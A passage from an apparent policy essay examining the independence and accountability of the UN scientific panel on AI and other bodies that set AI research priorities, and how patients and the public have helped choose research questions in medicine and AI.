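Formal representation is weaker. The patient in Lagos who relies on a medical chatbot shares a nationality with one member, a professor in Canada, but did not choose her and cannot dismiss her. Nigeria's government could vote on the list of appointments, but it can't tell the professor what to write, because members serve in a personal capacity. The UN limited this kind of representation on purpose, because a member who took instructions from her government would represent it more reliably but be less independent as a scientist.

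### How much control governments keep

The formal rules protect the members well from government influence. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel had full discretion over the report, and the UN's *FAQ* states that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Three editors from the United Nations University helped with drafting but answered to the panel on content.

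These rules give governments no right to edit the panel's text. That answers one of the questions Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden raised in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026): whether governments could filter the panel's output. But governments still control the panel's subject, timetable, money and survival.

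They excluded military AI from the panel's scope, so its report left out lethal autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The 2015 open letter on such weapons showed that experts were interested in the subject, so a lack of interest does not explain the gap. A funder who used the report to look for neglected topics would not find this one.

The panel's reporting deadlines are set by the Global Dialogue. The members first met in March 2026 and had to report before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The next annual report is due for a Dialogue in New York in May 2027. A fixed date stops experts from delaying for years, but three months gave them little time to consult outsiders or work through disagreements.

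The resolution gave the panel staff support only "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, provided money or other help. The UN published their names, as the resolution required, but Tucker and colleagues object that it did not publish the amounts or any conditions. They also find it awkward that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries depends on three rich governments and a private fund.

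The 2027 review may matter most. It comes close to accountability as Bovens defines it, because the Assembly can question the co-chairs, judge their work and let the panel lapse. The questioning has already begun. A United Nations transcript shows the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, opening a briefing by both co-chairs. Governments would lose much of this control if they could not end the panel.

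The same power could make members cautious. If the panel reported in May 2027 that a powerful country's tests of AI systems were close to worthless, that country could lobby others a few months later to end the panel. Members would see this risk even if nobody threatened them. A panel guaranteed to last ten years could write more freely, but it would also be harder to stop if its work was poor.

The panel also depends on its secretariat, which belongs to the UN's office for digital technologies. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the two, because the office has its own policy mandate. Amandeep Gill, who runs the office, has views on priorities. He told Balasyan (2026), who interviewed him for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, that worsening inequality was the greatest risk from AI. The headline, *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе*, quotes him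 as doubting that AI could destroy humanity by itself. His emphasis differs from the central warning about safeguards, which is a small sign that he does not dictate the findings. A barrier would still help, because outsiders can't see what influence his office has on drafts.

### Ties to AI companies

Four members work for large American technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. They count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, so the limit of two members per nationality did not limit how many came from American companies. The limit of two per affiliation also does little to restrict an industry whose companies share interests, because by itself it would allow 20 companies to fill the panel with two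 employees each.

Other members have business interests too. One is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI, and several have founded AI companies.

Before governments settled the design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a stricter rule, under which a central committee of experts would have "no direct ties to either industry or government". This would have excluded all four, along with the people who know the newest systems best. As the panel itself points out, developers see far more of their models than anyone outside. But employees usually can't share their company's secrets with a UN panel, which removes part of the advantage of having them as members. The panel could get much of the rest by questioning company researchers as witnesses, without giving them a say over the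 text.

It's hard to tell from a member's opinions whether her job has influenced them. At a UN event in September 2026, Barral, a Google executive, was asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer may have influenced that view, but The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports similar remarks at the same event by both co-chairs, neither of whom works for a large AI company. Ressa wanted a more nuanced debate, and Yoshua Bengio called for a rational discussion that included the severity of the risks.

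Financial ties can be less obvious than a salary. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, reported on 25 September 2026 that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's judgement, but it doesn't prove bias. Suppose a donor owns shares in an AI company and also pays for a panel member's laboratory. The member might criticise the company less to please the donor, or the donor might be paying her to find the company's mistakes. To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know how much the donor gave, what the money was for and which parts of the report the member wrote.

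A ban on all such ties would keep many specialists in extreme risks off the UN panel, because AI safety research depends heavily on a few donors, some of whom invest in AI companies. The panel might then give those risks too little attention.

Publishing the members' interests, as some other scientific bodies do, would be less drastic. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not require the UN to make them public, and it has no rule on recusal. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the first report, but they stress that this is not evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. The *FAQ* presents disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the panel's safeguards. These may work, but the public cannot check whether they do.

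The duty to disclose also covers only candidates and members. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, announced that several people in its community had contributed to the report. Outside help is normal in a large scientific assessment, but these contributors could influence which studies the panel relies on without having to disclose their interests.

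### Who decided what to emphasise?

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk so heavily, while covering the harms of existing systems in less depth. They note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. In a United Nations press release, for example, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

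The report is more balanced than this criticism suggests. Its summary of risks begins with child sexual abuse material, deepfakes, mental health and misinformation before loss of control. It also has sections on neglected languages, the concentration of computing power and children's rights. One passage describes machine translation that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

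The critics have a stronger case when they say that outsiders can't tell how the panel chose and ordered its topics. Members may have judged that weak safeguards were the most important finding, or those who study safeguards may have argued harder for their topic. A published method would help a funder tell which happened. It could be as simple as a list of criteria and a record of the topics members considered and dropped.

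Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel relies heavily on results from developers and people close to them, even though it warns that companies design most of the tests of their own systems. This is only partly fair. The panel's chart of test scores, for instance, uses data that the research institute Epoch AI compiled. But outside researchers often depend on companies for access, and the panel could have explained how it allowed for that.

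Other critics doubt that any method could make these choices purely scientific. The panel describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, replies that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. He argues that the UN has long assumed that poorer countries need to adopt AI and has mainly asked how they can do so. A research funder who shared this assumption might pay for ten studies of how clinics in Lagos should introduce chatbots and none of whether the clinics would do more good by spending the money on nurses instead.

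But the panel does not treat AI as beneficial in itself. It reported that AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease, and attributed the benefit partly to an existing care network that followed up with patients. McNeil's point still holds for the choice of questions, where Heather Douglas and Philip Kitcher also see a role for values.

Even the way a panel defines AI can affect what researchers emphasise. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes them as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this leaves out the developers. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to depend on it, a researcher using the panel's definition might study what the chatbot learned,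 while one using the OECD's might ask why the company designed it to keep users talking. This effect is speculative, and the panel did say elsewhere in its report that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm from AI-driven persuasion.

### What a broad consensus leaves out

The General Assembly set up the panel to synthesise research, and the panel understands this to include documenting where scientists disagree. Yet its first report represents "a broad consensus", with a disclaimer that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Readers can't tell which points members objected to or who objected.

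As with the Asilomar principles, a funder can't tell from a sentence that all 40 members accepted whether one member dissented or the panel was evenly split. It would help if the panel published the split, and even more if it published the members' reasons.

Experts disagree about some of what the panel covers. At the September event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risk from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. A funder choosing between two programmes most needs help with these extrapolations.

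The panel could reply that it had three months and called its report preliminary. It has also promised wider consultation and further briefs. There is also a reasonable argument against counting votes, because votes can make a scientific question look like an election and members might feel pressure to side with their country or employer. The panel could reduce that pressure by publishing the arguments for each position without names, but this would make it harder for readers to check for conflicts of interest.

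### How other panels deal with governments and companies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives them much more control over its text. Scientists write the long chapters, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The scientists attend the approval session and can resist wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments find it easier to soften or delete a finding than to reverse it. In 2014, for example, governments cut one summary's charts of emissions by country income group, though the underlying report kept the information.

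In return, governments find it hard to dismiss a sentence they have approved. The summary gains authority because countries with opposing interests have accepted every line. A scientist might prefer a blunter text, but a negotiator may find a bland one more useful because her opponents have already agreed to it.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* gives more power to one scientist, its chair, Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, Britain commissioned him after a summit in November 2023. Participating governments nominate an international panel of experts to advise him, but he and the writers he recruits decide on the content. They published an interim version about six months after the summit and the full report in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the project with accomplishing a great deal in a short time.

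The drawback of this speed is that one government chose the chair, and the advisers can criticise his decisions but not overrule them. The UN's members elected Bengio as co-chair, which gives him a broader mandate there, but his two roles make the reports less independent of each other. The Singapore Consensus is not a fully separate judgement either, because it drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report.

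In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a mixed group of 52 experts, including academics, campaigners and many people from industry, to write ethical guidelines for AI. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry dominated the group and that only four members were ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. He wrote that the group dropped the phrase after industry members objected, and described what remained as "critical concerns". He called the process ethics washing, although he thought the resulting guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

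This is one participant's account, and the red lines were policy demands rather than findings. Industry members could say they opposed bans for good reasons. But the account shows how seeking consensus can give a well-represented interest a veto over wording, even if the sponsor never intervenes. Company employees make up a much smaller part of the UN panel, where the four from large American firms hold a tenth of the seats. They would have more influence if the panel refused to publish anything that a single member opposed.

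The four bodies divide control in different ways.

| Body | Who selects the experts | Who settles the wording |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau elected by governments, mostly from government nominees | Governments, line by line, for the summary |
| UN panel on AI | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The members, by broad consensus |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, who recruits writers | The chair and writers |
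| EU expert group | The European Commission | The members, many of them from industry |

### Where the two aims conflict

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, describes the problem as a fragile balance in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

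To see the trade-off, suppose scientists draft the finding "Companies' own safety tests miss serious failures that outside testers find." Under the IPCC's procedure, a government with a large AI industry might insist on "may miss some failures". This is weaker, but that government has accepted it. Under the UN panel's procedure, the sentence has to satisfy scientists from 37 countries, including four employees of the companies concerned. Governments can't change it, but any of them can say that it never agreed to it. The chair of the International AI Safety Report could keep the original sentence even if several advisers objected, but critics could then dismiss it as the opinion of a scientist whom Britain chose.

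Governments weaken a panel's independence most when they control the wording of its reports. They do less damage by helping to choose its members, provided they can't instruct or remove them afterwards. Governments have roughly this limited role in the UN panel, which suits a body that mainly produces evidence. It would be less suitable for a body that handed out research money, because taxpayers would have a stronger claim to control that body's decisions through their governments.

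Limiting governments' role in a panel can also make its experts more dependent on philanthropists or companies, which must fund the panel if no state does. Tucker and colleagues propose that governments pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one country's money to a particular result. The panel would still depend on governments as a group, but no single government could threaten it by withdrawing its money.

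Several of their other proposals involve no trade-off. The panel could publish its method for ranking topics, summaries of its meetings and the arguments on both sides of a dispute without giving any government more power over the text. The UN could publish members' interests and set up a committee to manage conflicts. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she has some stake in its success.

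None of these changes would include the patient in Lagos or the rejected job applicant among the people who decide which harms deserve more research. Even if governments choose experts from every region and publish every document, nearly all of those people will still be experts.

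## Can members of the public set research priorities?

People without scientific training have often helped to choose research questions, mostly in medicine. *Involving stakeholders in research priority setting*, a review covering all fields, found 731 projects published by the end of 2020 that involved stakeholders, who can include professionals as well as patients and the public. The best of these projects ask people which questions they want answered, while surveys about AI mostly ask what people fear.

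### How patients choose questions for health research

The James Lind Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* (2023) sets out the best-documented procedure. The alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten questions about a health condition that they most want researchers to answer. It calls each exercise a partnership, and each one follows roughly the same steps:

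1. A steering group of about 12 patients, carers and clinicians decides what the partnership will cover. A neutral adviser chairs it.
2. The group invites patients, carers and clinicians to send in their unanswered questions, usually through an online survey.
3. An information specialist merges similar questions and checks them against existing research. Questions that reliable, up-to-date reviews have already answered drop out.
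4. Patients, carers and clinicians rank the remaining questions in a second survey, and the top 20 to 30 go to a workshop.
5. At the workshop, small groups rank the questions. Facilitators combine the rankings, change who sits in each group and repeat the exercise until everyone agrees on a top ten.
6. The steering group publishes the list and takes it to funders.

Researchers who do not treat patients can help but cannot vote, and drug companies cannot take part. These rules prevent most of the people who would be paid for the research from choosing it. The workshop has only about 30 people, according to Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, so everyone else has to take part through the surveys.

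*Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Drury, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership on congenital heart disease, meaning heart defects present from birth. The first survey drew 524 responses containing 1,060 valid questions. Over many weeks, the steering group combined these into 108 questions, 59 about children and pregnancy and 49 about adults. About 250 people ranked each set, and two workshops on consecutive days in June 2022 each produced a top ten.

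The steering group had separated the two sets because it expected parents to outnumber adult patients. Parents did send 47% of the first responses, compared with 21% from adults with the disease. Only the adult list included four of its questions, on subjects such as pregnancy and heart failure, and Drury and colleagues think most of these might have dropped out of a single list. The other six priorities came from the same questions on both lists, although different people attended the two workshops. This suggests that the result did not depend heavily on who attended.

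### What patients want tested and what researchers test

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments in the first 14 partnerships' priorities with those in clinical trials that were recruiting in Britain. The priorities included 126 treatments, and a random sample of trials registered between 2003 and 2012 included 1,867. The table gives the corrected percentages from the paper's erratum.

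| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological treatments | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Other, such as exercise, psychological therapy, education and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The commercial figures are unsurprising, because drug companies test drugs. But drugs also made up twice as large a share of the non-commercial trials as of the partnerships' priorities, even though the funders of those trials had no drug to sell. Crowe and colleagues suggest that researchers never think of some questions. In the partnership on asthma, for example, patients and clinicians strongly supported research on breathing exercises, and a funder later paid for a trial. Drug trials are also easier to design than trials of therapy or social care. AI safety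 research may have a similar bias, since few of the safety papers in Silva's study involved people.

The study can't show whether researchers responded to the lists, because it compared priorities with trials from the same years. It covered only the highest priorities for 14 conditions, and the trial register may have missed other kinds of research on non-drug treatments. Iain Chalmers, one of the study's authors, also helped to found the alliance. But an earlier study of knee arthritis found the same mismatch. Drug trials dominated the published research, while patients and clinicians showed little enthusiasm for them.

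### Do funders pay for the top ten?

Nobody knows how many of the James Lind Alliance's priorities have led to funded research. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships and were aware of no formal audit. Large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities, according to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*.

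Studies of particular medical conditions give a partial answer. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* examined research on people on or nearing dialysis. Only about a fifth of it addressed the ten questions that mattered most to patients and their caregivers, and four of the ten received almost no attention.

*Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance Priorities?* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) matched 452 British studies, worth nearly £113 million, to 23 questions from a partnership on childhood cancer. Studies that dealt at least partly with the partnership's top priority, finding effective and kinder treatments, received £94.2 million. Five questions received no funding, including the one children had ranked first, how to make being in hospital a better experience.

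The partnership can't take much credit for the £94.2 million. About 85% of the studies on treatments were at the laboratory stage, and funders would probably have supported many of them anyway. The count also starts in January 2020, the year the partnership began collecting questions, so some grants came before the list. Funders may have left the neglected question alone because they saw it as a demand for better services rather than a topic for research. Children wanted better food, internet access, toys and open visiting, which a hospital could provide without waiting for a study.

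Researchers told Staley and colleagues that they used a top ten list of priorities to strengthen the case for studies they already planned. The interviewers heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a listed priority or dropped a topic because it wasn't listed. Seven years after priorities were set for Lyme disease, whose chronic form is medically contested, no British research had addressed any of them. The interviews were few and included no comparison group, but most of the interviewees had led or taken part in partnerships, so they had good reason to mention successes.

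A James Lind Alliance partnership on hearing loss identified nine funded projects on its priorities, and several charities used their priority lists to choose grants. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, which pays for the alliance's central staff, also has a standing invitation for studies that address partnerships' priorities. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* advertised a round that included priorities for end-of-life care, which a partnership had updated in 2025.

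A list written entirely by clinicians had more visible results. In 2015 a research network in children's emergency medicine chose its priorities by surveying its own members, without patients or families. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies have since addressed most of those priorities. The members could do the research themselves, without having to persuade someone else to do it as patients must.

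### A national agenda from 11,700 questions

The Dutch government consulted the public on a national research agenda covering all of science. In November 2014 it asked a coalition of universities, research organisations and employers' federations to write the agenda within a year. According to the official account by the Dutch National Research Agenda, anyone living in the Netherlands could submit a question for scientists on a website in April 2015, and a popular television talk show encouraged viewers to take part. Individuals sent 7,080 questions and organisations sent 4,620.

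The organisers had planned for experts to assess every question, but 11,700 were too many. Software sorted them into clusters, and five expert juries reorganised these into 248, each with one overarching question. The juries wanted challenging questions that researchers could study within ten years and that Dutch groups could handle or reasonably learn to handle. About 900 people then discussed the clusters at three conferences. The juries reduced the number to 195, and a writing group of mainly coalition staff reduced it to 140, because the steering committee wanted no more than 150.

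Each final question therefore stood for about 84 original ones. Suppose a woman asked why a computer rejected her loan application, and the juries put her question under a broad one about computers and society. A researcher could then study how to make lending software faster and still claim to be working on the public's agenda. The digital version linked the original questions to the final ones, so a reader could at least look up what she had asked.

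The government had also expected a small number of priority themes but did not get them. The juries grouped questions instead of choosing among them, and the conferences put off the choice again. The organisers blamed the shortage of time and the lack of prospects for new money, which gave the participating organisations little reason to give anything up. The list had 140 questions, so nearly every organisation could find its own interests on it.

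Funding came later, and Erasmus Magazine's *32 million for Dutch National Research Agenda* reported an early sum of €32 million. In 2018 the Dutch research council, NWO, took over the agenda, and Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* gives its budget as €130 million a year. Researchers and civil society organisations had meanwhile formed 25 networks around the questions, according to the Dutch official gazette, Staatscourant (2025). NWO's *NWA ORC 2024* states that these networks proposed the themes for a call in 2024, each theme based on one or more of the 140 questions. The public had submitted the original questions, but experts wrote the agenda's final questions and the networks decided which ones came first.

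### A citizens' board on genetic research

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents helped decide whether a line of research could go ahead. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory there for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. After public hearings that summer, the city council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed a review board of eight residents.

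None of the eight members worked with recombinant DNA. They included a doctor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked as a nurse, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who studied science policy. For several months they questioned scientists on both sides of the debate, including at a session arranged like a trial. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under federal safety guidelines with extra local precautions. The council turned their advice into law in February.

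The board is good evidence that people from outside a field can reach a careful judgement on a technical risk if they have months to do it and can hear rival experts. Its conclusion also counts against the fear that lay people will ban whatever sounds frightening. But an official selected the eight members, so they were not a representative sample of the public and may have been unusually able or patient. Their task was also narrow: the city asked them whether the experiments threatened public health in Cambridge, not whether they would rather have Harvard study something else.

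### Public input on AI

Most public exercises on AI have concerned how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works to give the public more influence over technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants used an online tool to vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

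Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and turned widely supported statements into principles, which overlapped by about half with the company's existing constitution. They trained one model on the public principles and another on the existing constitution. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public principles showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for its commercial models. Participants therefore had some influence on a product, though the company decided how much.

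OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding which rules AI systems should follow. It said from the start that the results would not bind the company. The teams reported within about eight months. In 2025, OpenAI compared its rules for models with the views of about 1,000 people and changed some of the rules. Also in 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum with several technology companies where members of the public would discuss how AI agents should behave.

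Governments have used citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, usually with quotas, to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In early 2024, for example, an assembly of 60 people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI. The table shows what people were asked to decide in each case.

| Exercise | Subject |
|---|---|
| James Lind Alliance partnerships | Research priorities |
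| Dutch National Research Agenda | Research priorities |
| Cambridge review board | Whether research could go ahead, and under which safety rules |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | How a model behaves |
| OpenAI's grants and later consultation | How models behave, and how to consult people about it |
| Stanford's forum | How AI agents behave |
| Belgian citizens' panel | Public policy on AI |

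None of the AI exercises in the table asked people to divide a research budget, so they are weak evidence about whether the public can set research priorities for AI. The methods could still be used for this purpose. An online vote could include statements such as "Researchers should test whether chatbots give worse medical advice in Yoruba than in English". The patient in Lagos would not need to know how a chatbot works to have an opinion on that.

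### Why a lottery helps, and what it misses

An open invitation tends to reach people who are already involved. The partnership on congenital heart disease tried hard to avoid this, because severe heart defects are about twice as common among babies of South Asian or Black heritage in Britain as among white babies. Its organisers translated the survey into six languages, distributed posters through mosques and appeared on a Muslim television channel. Drury and colleagues report that nobody completed a translated survey. Of the 387 patients, parents and other relatives who responded, 17 identified as Asian and two as Black. Approaching families at clinic appointments was the only method that seemed to help.

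The organisers of a lottery choose whom to invite, but people can still refuse. Suppose the imaginary foundation wants a citizens' assembly of 100 people to advise on its $20 million. It sends invitations to 10,000 addresses chosen at random, and 400 people volunteer. Of these, 240 are graduates, although graduates make up only 35% of the population. If the foundation drew 100 volunteers at random without quotas, it would expect about 60 to be graduates.

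The foundation therefore reserves 35 seats for graduates and 65 for everyone else:

- Each graduate volunteer has a 35 in 240 chance of a seat, or 14.6%.
- Each of the other 160 volunteers has a 65 in 160 chance, or 40.6%.

This makes up for the difference in who volunteered, though it looks unfair to the graduates. If the invitations matched the population, 3,500 went to graduates and 6,500 to other people. When the invitations arrived, a graduate had a 35 in 3,500 chance of joining the assembly and anyone else had a 65 in 6,500 chance, which is 1% for both.

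The quota does not correct for traits that the foundation did not measure. Suppose 1,000 of the people invited already follow AI closely, and they make up half of the volunteers, among graduates and non-graduates alike. The assembly will then have about 50 members who follow AI closely, when a true cross-section would have ten. Each of those 1,000 people had a 5% chance of a seat, about nine times the chance for each of the other 9,000.

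The foundation could ask volunteers how closely they follow AI and set a quota for that too. But it would need to know how closely the whole population follows AI, and every extra quota makes it harder to fill the seats. Paying members and covering childcare might help more, because people with no special interest in AI would have another reason to accept.

A lottery suits some questions better than others. The James Lind Alliance relies on people who know a condition from experience, and the harms programme could similarly rely on patients who have used medical chatbots or applicants rejected by an algorithm. The control programme has no equivalent group, because nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. Since everyone could suffer from one, a cross-section of the population is a reasonable group to ask, though its members would depend much more on what experts told them.

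### Organisers and experts can still steer the result

Whoever defines the scope of a priority-setting exercise can decide part of the outcome in advance. The steering group on congenital heart disease wanted research that could help patients within a decade, so it excluded questions about the causes of the disease and said so in the survey. People still sent in 129 questions about causes, most of them from parents, and none could reach the top ten. Drury and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed research that would matter greatly to future generations, and they plan to examine the excluded questions separately.

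This partnership at least recorded what it excluded. If the foundation asked its assembly only how to spend money on medical chatbots, members who cared more about loss of control of AI would have no way to register that priority. The foundation could let members propose topics outside the scope and publish the proposals it turned down. It would still need to set some limit, because an assembly can't compare AI research with everything else the money could buy.

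Experts can also dominate a discussion, especially when they supply all the evidence. The alliance's facilitators try to balance speaking time between professionals and lay people, and the Cambridge board heard from scientists who disagreed with one another, but neither method removes the problem. Patients and clinicians vote together in a partnership, so the final list doesn't show what patients would have chosen alone. Bish and colleagues could identify the children's first choice only because the organisers had recorded the children's top five separately.

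Experts have more control after the workshop, when somebody turns a broad priority into a study. Staley and colleagues found that few partnerships involved patients at that stage. One partnership had asked how parenting styles affect treatment for young people with mental health problems, but funders thought the question was about parents who were mentally ill themselves. Another funder advertised funding for a priority without consulting the people who had written it, and worded the call so badly that nobody could write a proposal.

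Parents of disabled children prevented a similar mistake. In response to a research priority on managing continence, a public funder had asked for a survey of practice in the National Health Service. The parents pointed out that such a survey would miss everything families did for themselves. The researchers they were working with included this point in their application and won the grant, and two of the parents joined the study as co-investigators.

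### Participation without influence

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses public involvement to look legitimate without giving up any control. The foundation would be guilty of this if it had already chosen the control programme and asked participants to give up their weekends for an assembly meant to make the choice look democratic.

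Health research shows that participation can also fail without bad faith. Before Bish and colleagues' study, representatives of 16 cancer funders met to discuss the new priorities. The topics they believed they were funding largely matched the topics they thought they should fund. Bish and colleagues later found five questions with no funding, although 17 of the funders they contacted declined to provide data or did not reply. A funder can sincerely support a list of priorities while assuming that someone else is funding the unpopular ones.

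Comparing Cambridge with the Netherlands suggests that power and money matter more than the number of participants. In Cambridge, eight residents changed the law because they advised a council that could pass one. Thousands of Dutch people sent in questions, but there was little money to fund the resulting agenda for the first few years. If the foundation set aside $5 million for whatever its assembly ranked first, members would know that their choice counted, and the trustees would have to explain why if they spent the money on something else.

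### Time and cost

The James Lind Alliance expects a partnership to last 12 to 18 months. Its congenital heart disease partnership took 15 months from the steering group's first meeting to the workshops, and another six to publish its results. The Dutch agenda took nine months, which its organisers found very stressful, and the Cambridge board took about five. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, approved its first grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

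Partnerships are cheap by the standards of research, costing £60,000 to £80,000 on average, according to Drury and colleagues. Their own main costs were £42,000 for staff, £8,500 for two workshops, £5,500 for travel and £4,500 in payments to patients and members of the public. At recent exchange rates, an average partnership would cost the foundation about 0.5% of its $20 million, but outsiders have to find the money. The partnership on heart disease relied on a donation from the fashion entrepreneur George Davies, who had a relative with the disease, so a wealthy donor's interest helped to determine which patients set priorities.

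For AI research, delay is a more serious objection than cost. A list of questions about one company's chatbot could be out of date before the workshop takes place. Questions about people's needs last longer. "Do patients delay seeing a doctor because a chatbot reassured them?" will still be worth asking after several new models have come out, and researchers can decide which model to test once the study is funded.

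Organisers could also save time. Checking whether existing research answers a question is one of the slowest steps in a partnership, and AI tools might speed it up if someone reviews the results. A standing assembly could meet every few months without recruiting new members each time, though its members would gradually become less like the public they were drawn from.

The foundation could spend part of the $20 million on urgent projects while the assembly meets. A researcher who expects dangerous AI within a year might want all the money spent now, but that forecast is one of the claims the assembly would need to hear and question.

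## How can an agenda-setting body be made to answer for its choices?

A citizens' assembly can tell the foundation's trustees what it wants studied, but it can't make them follow its advice or explain why they ignored it. Making them do either requires what Bovens calls a forum, which can judge the trustees and impose consequences. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two views of who has the right to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, that right belongs to whoever gave the body its power, and in the participation model, to the people its decisions affect.

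People can disagree about whether an institution is accountable because they hold different models of accountability. World Bank officials consider themselves accountable because they answer to the governments that created and fund the bank. Campaigners call the bank unaccountable because it doesn't answer to the poor people its loans affect. Similarly, a grantmaker can answer fully to her donor but not at all to a patient in Lagos whom her choices affect.

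### Who can call each body to account

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that operate in world politics:

- **Hierarchical:** superiors dismiss or restrict people who work under them.
- **Supervisory:** one organisation oversees another, as governments oversee the World Bank through its executive board.
- **Fiscal:** funders demand reports and can withhold money.
- **Legal:** courts decide whether a body has followed formal rules.
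- **Market:** customers, investors or donors take their money elsewhere.
- **Peer:** similar organisations judge a body and may stop cooperating with it.
- **Reputational:** the public and other organisations lose respect for it.

They did not study AI research, but their scheme also fits the bodies that set its agendas.

| Body | Mechanisms that can reach it | Mechanisms that mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
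| Organisers of an open letter | Fiscal and market (they compete for donors); peer and reputational (they need people to sign the next letter); hierarchical, if they are employees | Supervisory (nobody delegated power to them); legal, except for fraud or libel |
| Private foundation | Legal (courts can punish fraud but not a poor choice of topic); fiscal, if a living donor supplies the money; hierarchical, for staff; reputational | Supervisory (no organisation oversees its priorities); market (it sells nothing); peer (it can act alone) |
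| AI company | Hierarchical (directors can dismiss managers); market (customers and investors can leave); legal and supervisory (states regulate it); reputational | Fiscal, unless it needs public grants; peer (rivals gain from its mistakes) |
| Government institute | Hierarchical, supervisory and fiscal (ministers and legislators control posts, mandate and budget); legal; peer (institutes abroad); reputational | Market (it has no customers) |
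| UN panel on AI | Supervisory (the General Assembly can let it lapse); fiscal (it needs voluntary contributions); peer (scientists can dispute its findings); reputational | Hierarchical (members take no instructions); legal (the UN has immunity in national courts); market |

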